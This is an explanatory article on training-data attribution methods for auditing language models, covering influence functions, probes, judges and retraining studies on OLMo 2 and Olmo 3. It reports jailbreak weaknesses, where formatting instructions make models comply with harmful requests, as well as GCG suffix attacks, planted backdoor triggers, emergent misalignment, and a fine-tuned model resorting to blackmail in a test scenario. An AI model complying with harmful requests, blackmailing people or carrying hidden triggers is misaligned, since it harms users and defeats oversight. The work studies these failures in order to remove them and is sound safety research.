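Compression makes it possible to store the gradients. At two bytes per number, a full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for Olmo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples would take about 32 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces the total to 37 gigabytes.

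All of these scores rest on doubtful assumptions. Their derivation requires the model's parameters to be at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the score estimates. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable or inaccurate on larger networks.

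### Comparing activations

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for a piece of text. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a model on prompts that elicit a behaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones. The average result is a *difference vector*, the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model on those prompts. They did the same for each training example and compared the two vectors by *cosine similarity*:

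$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. On prompts that draw harmful answers, the average activation is (1, 1) before fine-tuning and (4, 5) afterwards. The difference vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table compares it with invented difference vectors for three training examples.

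| Training example | Difference vector | Length | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer to a harmful request | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Long adventure story | (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| Refusal | (0, −5) | 5 | −20 | −20 / (5 × 5) = −0.80 |

The compliant answer ranks first, the story second and the refusal last. Without the division by length, the story would have ranked first, because fine-tuning changed its activation most overall, even though that change was less closely aligned with the direction of the harmful behaviour. LESS does the same calculation with gradients.

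Dividing by length can also favour sentence fragments. When Sindlinger and colleagues used normalised gradients to trace factual statements to Wikipedia sentences, 22% of the top results were fragments without a main verb, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

A *probe* replaces the difference vector with a direction learned from labelled text. Rosser and Lee had a larger Olmo model write responses that strongly showed a behaviour and others that strongly lacked it. They then trained a logistic regression to separate the two groups by their activations. If *w* is the direction it learned, *h*(*x*) is the average activation of a training example and μ is the average over the training set, the score is

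$$s(x) = \frac{w^\top (h(x) - \mu)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Xiao and Aranguri also used probes in their study of OLMo 2's preference data.

Probe scores take little compute because they need only one pass through the model for each example and no gradients. However, they measure how strongly an example expresses a behaviour rather than how much the model would learn from it. If the model already answers the same way, training on the example changes little. A variant called *projection difference* corrects for this by subtracting the activation for the model's own response to the same prompt.

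### Judges and repeated training

A judging method needs only the text of the training examples. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash score each example from −5 to 5 against a description of the behaviour. They told the judge to ignore the topic and look for habits in the response, such as accepting a questionable request without objection. They refined the prompt on 100 examples, using a stronger model's scores as the standard. A judge can work from a description of almost any behaviour, including ones that no existing harm classifier covers, but it will miss an example whose effect on the model isn't visible in the text.

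Repeated training gets closest to the counterfactual definition of a cause. In principle, an auditor could compute the *Shapley value* of an example, which averages the change in the model's behaviour when the example is added to each possible subset of the others. This takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> training runs for *n* examples, or more than a million for 20 examples. A more practical approach is to train models on a limited number of random subsets, record how each one behaves, and fit a simpler model that predicts the behaviour from which examples were included.

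Repeated training can also be used to test the methods that need less compute. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, then trained 400 more versions to see how changes to the data affected its loss on 50 test passages. For each method, they predicted the effect of a change by adding up the scores of the examples involved, then calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured results.

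| Method | What it does | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this with a few segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses one checkpoint and approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses one checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

EK-FAC's scores therefore predicted the effect of retraining only weakly. MAGIC's were nearly perfect, but it has to save and replay the training run, so nobody can apply it to the pretraining of a model whose developer released only the final parameters. The test measured how well the model predicts ordinary text, so it does not show how well any of these methods would predict a change in refusals.

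### Harmful responses consist mostly of ordinary text

A jailbroken response can be hundreds of words long, most of which would also fit in a harmless answer. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so the common words can outweigh the few that make it harmful. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this by using single tokens as the target. Words such as "and" or "the" were almost useless for finding unsafe training examples, while "poison" and "weapon" worked several times better.

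DABUF's target is a set of training examples that people have confirmed as unsafe, rather than the model's responses. To find them, the classifier Llama Guard 3 first screens the whole training set and flags fewer than 200 examples, which people check by hand. DABUF then ranks the training set by cosine similarity to the target, using compressed, Adam-adjusted gradients as LESS does, and removes the top 100 examples.

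To test it, Pan and colleagues hid 97 harmful exchanges from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, among 41,700 other training examples. In a second test they hid 65 harmful responses from the XSTest-Response dataset. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 100% if every hidden example ranks above all the others and around 0.2% for a random order. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the WildGuard classifier for comparison.

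| Ranking method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the model's own responses | 4.7% | 35.4% |
| DABUF | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| WildGuard | 44.5% | 85.9% |

The choice of target mattered far more than the choice between attribution and a classifier. WildGuard did better on XSTest-Response, which Pan and colleagues explain by the dataset's explicit harms, the kind that classifiers train on.

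Retraining without the 100 training examples DABUF ranked highest produced the lowest attack success rate in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the test sets were tiny. For Llama-3-8B on ToxicChat, the rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, compared with 90.0% when WildGuard selected the examples. There were only 30 test prompts, so DABUF's lead over WildGuard is a single prompt. Gemma-2-9B improved more, from 90.0% to 66.7%, compared with 80.0% with WildGuard. The published comparison has no control that removed 100 examples at random.

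DABUF also relies on a classifier to find some harmful examples first, because those examples go into the target. If the classifier completely misses one kind of harmful example, the ranking may miss it too. Pan and colleagues drew the hidden examples in each test from a single source, and they acknowledge that a real dataset would probably contain a more varied mixture.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found the same problem in pretraining data. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score every document for its influence on toxic completions, and retrained the model without the highest-scoring ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half reduced it by a third, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 21%. High-scoring documents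 were often full of punctuation and common words that had nothing to do with toxicity.

IF-Guide, their alternative, changes the score in two ways. It subtracts each example's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, which cancels much of what the two have in common. It also scores every token separately, so that a document with one toxic paragraph does not count as toxic throughout. For token *j* of document *i*, the score is

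$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x_{ij})$$

where each *ḡ* is the average gradient of the log-probability over a set of completions. IF-Guide ranks documents by how many tokens score in the top 1% and by the total of those scores. Working down the list, it flags the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has flagged 2% of the corpus.

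The flagged tokens stay in the data, but training treats them differently. With *T* as the set of flagged tokens, the loss for a document is

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j)$$

The second sum has the opposite sign, so training makes those tokens less likely in their context. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1.

For Pythia-1B, IF-Guide reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts from 59.1% to 6.5%. Filtering the data with a toxicity classifier reduced it only to 35.7%. This comparison favours IF-Guide and doesn't show how much of the gain came from better scoring, because IF-Guide penalised the text it selected, whereas the classifier's selections were replaced with clean text. IF-Guide also made the models less fluent, raising perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia-1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama-3.2-1B.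 Applying the method as fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining largely avoided this.

These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the models had no refusal training to bypass. Coalson and colleagues attacked versions of Pythia-410M with GCG, which automatically searches for a suffix that makes a chosen completion more likely. The attack produced toxic text for 22% of prompts with the IF-Guide model, compared with 39% to 43% with the ordinary model and a version trained with DPO. A safety-trained chat model might respond differently to the attack.

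Kowal and colleagues changed the target more radically. An ordinary influence function explains the exact words of a test response, including irrelevant ones. When they traced a violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the most influential groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. (They formed these groups with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable features.)

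Concept Influence instead asks which examples strengthen an internal direction *v* that represents the behaviour, such as a probe for malice. In the influence formula, *f* becomes the strength of that direction in the model's activation *a* on a test input:

$$f(\theta) = v^\top a(x_{\text{test}}; \theta)$$

The rest of the calculation, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same. Kowal and colleagues also showed how to derive the low-compute probe methods from this calculation. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and ignoring how the parameters of earlier layers produce the activation, leaves only the alignment between *v* and the gradient of the training loss at that layer. Approximating that gradient by the difference between the training response and the model's own response gives projection difference. Dropping the model's own response gives a plain probe score, which they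 call a *vector filter*.

Each of these steps discards information, which makes the results worse when the training data looks different from the test. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four mixtures, each half harmless and half misaligned, then measured how malicious its answers to general questions became. Concept Influence was best at choosing which examples to remove in all four. The methods that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data was medical misinformation or extreme opinions, which resemble malicious answers. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on school mathematics with planted errors.

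They also tested on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of its English conversations raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best here, though malice scores were low throughout.

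### Tests with planted data

In a *planted-data test*, researchers add known bad examples to a dataset and check whether a method finds them. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat conversations. Training on such narrow bad advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model gives harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. For each method they tested, they removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest and retrained on the rest.

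| What they removed | Harmful examples among the 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.72% |
| Random examples | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Top scores from EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Top scores from activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Top scores from a probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Top scores from a language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| All harmful examples, using the true labels | 6,000 | 0% |

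EK-FAC, the most elaborate of these methods, did worst. It found clearly more harmful examples than random removal would, but the resulting rates of misaligned answers differed by less than two percentage points. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so a gap of that size could be sampling error.

The number of harmful examples that a method finds also only partly predicts how the model will behave once they are removed. EK-FAC removed 191 more of them than activation differences did, but the resulting model gave misaligned answers twice as often. Perhaps some harmful examples affect the model much more than others. Kowal and colleagues found signs of this too, since training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. Variation between training runs may also have contributed to the difference. *f-INE* (2025) tries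 to account for that variation in its influence estimates. Its planted-data test adds biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion to a fine-tuning dataset.

Gradient methods do better in other planted-data tests. Quirke and colleagues cite an experiment in which gradient attribution identified the data behind emergent misalignment, and removing that data helped as much as filtering with WildGuard, sometimes more. The attribution target was a set of the model's own answers, weighted by how misaligned a judge rated each one. Target quality may explain some of the difference between studies, as it did for DABUF.

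All the tests so far assume that the auditor can describe the behaviour, but Kowal and colleagues tried one in which the auditor could not. They planted examples in the training data of a model with 33 million parameters to make it respond abnormally whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. They then looked for internal features that had appeared only through this training, without using any information about the trigger. Scoring training examples against those features ranked the planted ones almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95. The model was tiny and the abnormal responses were blatant, so the result is a proof of concept.

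### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Planted examples usually share a source. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, all the harmful examples were about finance and came from one dataset, while the harmless ones were general chat. A method could therefore score well by detecting the subject or style, without detecting what makes advice harmful. The judge was instructed to ignore the topic, but the test doesn't confirm that it did. The examples behind a naturally arising fault might cover many subjects and come from several annotators, with nothing in common except the fault they cause.

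The researchers also know how much to remove. Rosser and Lee's methods each removed 6,000 examples because there were 6,000 to find. An auditor of a real dataset doesn't know how many there are, and setting the cut-off too high deletes useful data.

The most important difference is probably that planted data is known to be the cause. Rosser and Lee chose their mixture because the harmless half alone does not produce misalignment, so removing the other half is certain to work. A natural behaviour may come from an earlier stage of training, or from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. This may be why the same methods rarely beat random removal on habits that Olmo 3 appeared to pick up in SFT, such as using bold text or telling users their feelings are valid. Refusal was the exception. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other habits but did not increase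 refusal, which suggests that refusal depends on a more specific part of the data. That is encouraging for audits of safety data, though finding the examples that teach refusal differs from finding those that undermine it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues had less success with refusal. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), they used EK-FAC to estimate which 2.5% of SFT examples most weakened refusal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. When they retrained the model without those examples, its safety score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%, rather than rising. The EK-FAC scores were still somewhat informative, since replacing the responses in selected examples with refusals had a much larger effect than doing so in random ones.

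Sindlinger and colleagues tested gradient methods on naturally occurring data whose effect they could verify. They chose four grammatical patterns, removed every sentence containing a given pattern from the training corpus, and trained small models with and without those sentences. They kept only the test cases that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the other got wrong, and checked whether the methods gave high attribution scores to the removed sentences. For the easiest pattern, up to 86% of the top ten results contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best gradient method reached 30%, while BM25, a keyword search, reached 100%. For facts about the world, the figure was at most 35%.

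Many of the other results were still relevant. For instance, a sentence in which a boy hurts his knee can help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". An auditor tracing a jailbreak should likewise expect a list that mixes direct causes with examples that supported the behaviour indirectly. The indirect examples would look innocent on their own, so they would be hard to tell from scoring errors.

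### What attribution costs

Scoring 1,000 training examples took Kowal and colleagues 1,161 seconds with an influence function, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian beforehand. At these speeds, scoring the 2.27 million examples in Olmo 3's SFT mix would take about a month with Concept Influence and a day and a half with the vector filter. Both jobs are easy to divide among many processors.

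Pretraining datasets are much larger, so scoring them takes far more computation. Coalson and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC needs 145 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, to score a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters. Scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase would therefore take roughly 860,000 processor-hours. They reduced the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens by batching gradients, using lower numerical precision and computing the scores on the much smaller Pythia-160M. At that rate, the full corpus would still take about 44,000 processor-hours. Scores from the small model worked nearly as well for training the larger ones, but the largest model in that comparison had only a billion parameters.

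Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Liu and colleagues report that the dattri-LLM library can run several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. Their speed test scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, so it shows that the calculation fits on the hardware but doesn't show that auditing a full dataset would be affordable for a model that large.

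Rosser and Lee ran EK-FAC on 25,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model, which took about two hours on eight H200s. Most of that time was spent estimating the curvature, and they could reuse the estimate for every behaviour. The judge had to process the whole dataset again for each new behaviour, which made it the most expensive method over five behaviours. To test each ranking, they also had to train a new model without the top-ranked examples, and those training runs took more time and money than the attribution did.

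## Removing or relabelling suspect examples and retraining

In 2026, two pairs of researchers tested attribution scores by editing the training data for Ai2's open models and retraining. Xiao and Aranguri removed most of a jailbreak weakness from OLMo 2 by editing 8% of its preference data. Rosser and Lee deleted up to a quarter of the SFT examples for a small-scale version of Olmo 3, but most of the habits they targeted hardly changed.

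### A weakness that appeared during preference training

After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refuses certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refuses them if the user asks plainly, but often complies if the user adds an instruction about format, such as a word limit. For example, Xiao and Aranguri tried asking for a message spreading false information about a business competitor. The SFT checkpoint refused in all 100 responses, with or without a word limit. The DPO checkpoint also refused the plain request every time, but complied in 95% of responses when the request included a word limit.

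A word limit does not disguise the request, so the failure looks like a case of competing objectives, in which following a formatting rule conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues could not trace such failures to their source because they had no access to the training data. OLMo 2's checkpoints from before and after DPO are public, and comparing them shows that the weakness emerged during DPO.

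The researchers first noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and drew their test prompts from it. They used a text search to find prompts with a formatting instruction attached, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the rest of each prompt was harmful. They sampled 100 responses to each of 120 of these prompts, for a total of 12,000 per model, and had GPT-5-mini score every response. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, the precision of the results depends mainly on the number of prompts. Harmful responses also rose after DPO on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and the rise was larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

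### Building a probe and ranking the pairs

To search the training data, Xiao and Aranguri needed a numerical description of the behaviour. They had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and added one to three formatting instructions from a list of 12 to each request. Both checkpoints answered each request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. The researchers kept a request only if the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers with the instructions but not without them, and the other checkpoint gave none in either case. Only 150 requests passed.

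For each of these 150, they took one response from each checkpoint and ran both through the SFT checkpoint, recording the average activation *h* at layer 20. The probe *v* is the average difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left(h(y_k^{\mathrm{DPO}}) - h(y_k^{\mathrm{SFT}})\right)$$

They then computed a similar difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the activation for the rejected response from that for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe:

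$$s_i = \cos\left(v,\; h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})\right)$$

A pair ranks high if its preferred response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's.

Before relying on the ranking, the researchers added the probe direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations during generation. The model began to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its answers to harmful requests without one hardly changed. The probe therefore captures something more specific than a general willingness to comply. However, the researchers also used this test to choose the layer, and they ran it on the same 120 prompts they later used to evaluate the retrained models. This may have given the probe a small advantage over the methods they compared it with.

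In all five top-ranked pairs, the preferred response is a compliant answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Most of the prompts are requests for crude or sexual comedy about real people or well-known characters, and one is for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal is preferred. One of the refused prompts is a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which most people would probably consider harmless.

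Such inconsistency is unsurprising given how Ai2 built the dataset. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. If some models complied and others refused, GPT-4o's grades determined which behaviour a model would learn from the pair.

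### What retraining showed

For each edit, Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and compared the resulting model with one retrained on the unedited data. The table shows the largest reductions they report in the rate of harmful responses, as a share of the baseline rate.

| Edit to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
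| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% | No significant change in school mathematics |

To choose the four models, they calculated what share of each model's preferred responses appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They did this for four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the best match. This variant can find a pair that closely resembles one instance of the behaviour even if it doesn't resemble the average.

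Dropping four models also changes much more of the dataset. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four, whereas 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset. The extra reduction may therefore come partly from the amount of data removed.

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One was LESS, the gradient method, which they adapted to DPO using the same 150 requests as its target. The other used GPT-5-mini as a judge to score the toxicity of both responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference between the scores. The probe's ranking gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better at 3,000 pairs, the smallest removal tested. An auditor who plans to read every flagged example before deleting it might therefore do better with one of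 the alternatives.

The judge had only a one-sentence instruction to rate toxicity. A longer instruction, which also asked whether the response followed the prompt's formatting instructions, did no better. In the planted finance test, where the judge had a detailed description of the behaviour, it beat every other method, so its weaker result here may be due more to the instruction than to a general weakness of judges.

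Scoring the whole dataset with the finished probe took about 12 hours on an H100 and cost around $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures exclude the work of building the probe, which required generating and scoring 3.2 million responses (100 from each of two checkpoints to each of 8,000 requests, with and without instructions). At the judge's rate of $500 for 756,000 responses, the scoring alone would have cost about $2,100. LESS needed the same 150 requests from this search as the probe did, but the judge did not need them. For a single behaviour, the judge may well have been the least expensive method overall, unless a much smaller search would have found enough requests.

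### How far this points to mislabelling

The removal experiment is better evidence about cause because it estimates the counterfactual effect of a group of examples. The researchers also removed equal numbers of pairs at random for comparison. Training without the 30,000 pairs led to 63% fewer harmful responses than training on the unedited data, so something in those pairs was responsible for most of the behaviour.

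Swapping the labels lowers the figure further, from 37 to 22. Xiao and Aranguri take this as a sign that the data contains systematically mislabelled pairs, and the top-ranked pairs support that interpretation. But training on swapped pairs also teaches the model to refuse, so it would probably refuse more even if the original labels had done no harm. The further drop therefore shows that swapping is a stronger remedy than deletion, but it adds little to the evidence that wrong labels caused the problem.

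It is also unclear how many of the 30,000 pairs are mislabelled. The published examples come from the extreme ends of the ranking. The small loss in mathematics after the swap suggests that some of the original labels were useful. Whether a label is wrong sometimes depends on the developer's rules, since one company might want its model to write a rude poem about a politician while another might not.

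The 37 harmful responses that remain after removal may come from bad pairs that ranked below the cut-off, or that the probe missed because they do not resemble the average behaviour closely enough. The better result from the best-match variant is some evidence for the second explanation. Ordinary, correctly labelled pairs may also contribute. A pair that prefers an answer of the requested length teaches the model to respect length limits, and thousands of these together might make it slightly more willing to follow the format than to refuse. No ranking would flag these pairs as harmful, and removing them would make the model worse at following instructions.

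An earlier experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model makes this more plausible. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compared the 1-billion-parameter model before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning, using one harmful request with a word limit. The model refused in all 50,000 responses before that stage and complied about once in 100 afterwards. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses no preference labels, so mislabelling at that stage can't explain the change. However, the experiment tested only one prompt and found a low rate of compliance, and the stage may only have strengthened a tendency left over from DPO.

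The same study offers a way to notice such changes before training finishes. At each token, it takes the model's scores for possible next tokens before and after some training, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

After 5% of the reinforcement learning run, ordinary sampling still produced 50,000 refusals, but sampling from the amplified scores produced compliance about once in 25 responses. The method can't estimate how common a behaviour is, because it is designed to exaggerate rare ones. But an auditor could use it to identify which behaviour to trace while there is still time to edit the data.

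### The same weakness with newer data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for similar effects in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They ran DPO on two Olmo and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all four became less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to Goodfire, the training data for the largest model was the older Tülu 3 set. Since the effect appears in two model families, the data is a more likely cause than a peculiarity of Olmo. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so part of the change was a general loss of caution, some of which users would welcome.

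As in OLMo 2, many of the responsible pairs ranked a compliant response above a refusal, often where the prompt used fiction to justify the request. Ai2 (2026) reasonably attributes only "part of the regression" to such pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering the data with *reward shaping*, which leaves every pair in place but changes what the model gains from it. DPO in effect gives each response a reward *r*, based on how far the model has moved towards it. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a score *s* for the unwanted concept:

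$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Suppose a compliant answer has a reward of 2 and a refusal has a reward of 1, and a probe for harmful compliance scores them 1 and 0. With λ at 1, both rewards become 1, and the pair no longer favours compliance. This is similar to deleting the pair, except that the model can still learn from other differences between the answers. With λ at 2, the compliant answer's reward drops to 0 while the refusal's stays at 1, so the pair favours refusal, as it would after a label swap. The developer can also choose any value of λ in between.

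Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering could stop the model from learning to comply, but it could not make the model refuse more than it learned to from the remaining data. The researchers also tried adding a refusal direction to the model's activations during training. Adding it on the preferred responses worked poorly and left the direction less effective at producing refusals afterwards. They suspect the model learned to counteract the direction because the data still rewarded the opposite behaviour.

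Filtering was less successful on some of the other behaviours the researchers found. In one cluster of pairs, the preferred response was a peculiar kind of fan fiction and the rejected response was a refusal to write it. The researchers used a text search to delete these pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. They think the model had already learned the behaviour during SFT, and that related pairs that did not match the search were enough to strengthen it.

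### Olmo 3 and the habits that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee met this difficulty with almost everything they tried to remove. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear in Olmo 3 during SFT:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political positions
- giving answers aligned with the Chinese government's views
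- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user.

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. Then they used each attribution method to rank about 25,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. They compared each retrained model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

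For six of the seven behaviours, targeted removal did little or no better than random removal. For validating feelings, removing 10% of the dataset did not make the model use the phrasing any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contain the word "valid" near a word such as "feeling" or "concern". For presenting both sides, continuing to remove examples in the order the judge ranked them reduced the behaviour no faster than random removal did.

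Rosser and Lee used a probe to choose which examples to remove, and in one run the retrained model cited ethical frameworks much less. However, it also scored like the untuned model on all the other behaviours, so the training run had failed to produce a proper assistant. Anyone who had measured only the target behaviour would have credited the probe with the drop.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that the judge or a probe ranked highest reduced refusals clearly more than removing random examples did, and the probe took much less compute to run. This is the reverse of the OLMo 2 result, because these examples protect the model, whereas the ones Xiao and Aranguri found undid the protection.

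Two further tests tie refusal to a specific part of the data. In the first, training only on coding problems brought out the other habits but not refusal. Training only on reasoning and science problems had the same result, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker after such narrow training. In the second, Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned, and was more common than in the model trained on the full sample minus its top 10%. Removing top-ranked examples weakened refusal and adding them restored it, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. These results do not identify the minimum set of examples needed, since 25% of the sample is over 6,000 examples.

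### Why most behaviours were hard to remove

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations. SFT may teach these habits through small contributions from nearly every example, so no subset would matter unless it made up most of the dataset. Or the model may have learned the habits before SFT, as part of a general representation of how an AI assistant talks, and almost any chat training brings them out.

They favour the second for Olmo 3. Between pretraining and SFT, the model is *mid-trained* on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, including data from Tülu 3. To see what it had learned by then, they cut off the published reasoning model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, its continuations were much like the published model's. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so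 the model probably did learn those two from SFT.

Yet filtering worked for refusal and not for validating feelings. Evidently, a behaviour learned in SFT can still be hard to filter out, perhaps because many examples that look unrelated contain milder forms of it.

The researchers also repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint that had not been through mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. This fits the idea that the model had learned much of the behaviour during mid-training. Even so, they found the improvement surprisingly small.

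Their training setup limits how far these results apply. To save money, they used LoRA and only 1% of the SFT data. The resulting model gave a usable assistant-style answer 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Much of the measured change in behaviour may have been the model's erratic progress towards answering questions at all. In a full training run, SFT might influence specific habits more, which would leave more for filtering to remove. Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO on the full preference dataset, which may account for some of the difference in results. Preference pairs also contrast two answers directly, so a wrong label trains the model towards the worse answer.

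One reader of Rosser and Lee's post objected that its title overstates the finding, and the researchers agreed that the finding does not concern the filtering of pretraining data. Another reader thought the cause was probably a shift in the model's persona, produced by features scattered throughout the text. This reader cited an experiment in which a hidden preference survived the removal of every example that seemed to express it. One of the researchers replied that subtle differences in meaning might explain that result, and that a specialist might see the preference in every document.

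The most concrete challenge concerned bold text. Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from their training data and found that the model used bold just as often. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help reported that stripping the markers did reduce bold text if it covered the right examples and not just the coding ones. The starting model in that replication used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original measurement. The reader warned that the questions were different and that the replication could contain subtle errors. Still, bold text is the easiest of the seven behaviours to count, and if its starting rate depends this much on the setup, the null results for the others need replication too.

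### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) separates the effect of prompts from that of responses. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo SFT data. One run used responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other used the original Olmo responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Only the model trained on Gemini's responses retained the two odd traits of doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

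For the confusion about dates, they then selected the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the trait, and swapping the two eliminated it. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the trait remained almost unchanged. The results for blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role play.

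These traits aren't jailbreaks, but the result matters for any audit that relies on deletion, because a deletion test can come out negative even when the auditor has found the most important examples. If a model learns a habit from many examples, it can still learn it from the rest after the clearest ones are deleted. Replacing those examples gives the model clear examples of the alternative. Swapping labels in OLMo 2 also reduced harmful responses more than deletion did, and Luo and colleagues changed refusal more by rewriting selected responses than by removing them.

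Replacing responses can also introduce new problems, because a model can learn more from a new response than its author intended. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, the researchers started with Olmo's responses and substituted Gemini's on 89 safety prompts that at least one of the models had refused. The rate of blackmail rose, even though those prompts were under 1% of the mix and were unrelated to blackmail. A developer who repairs safety data with another model's refusals would also need to test for that model's other behaviours.

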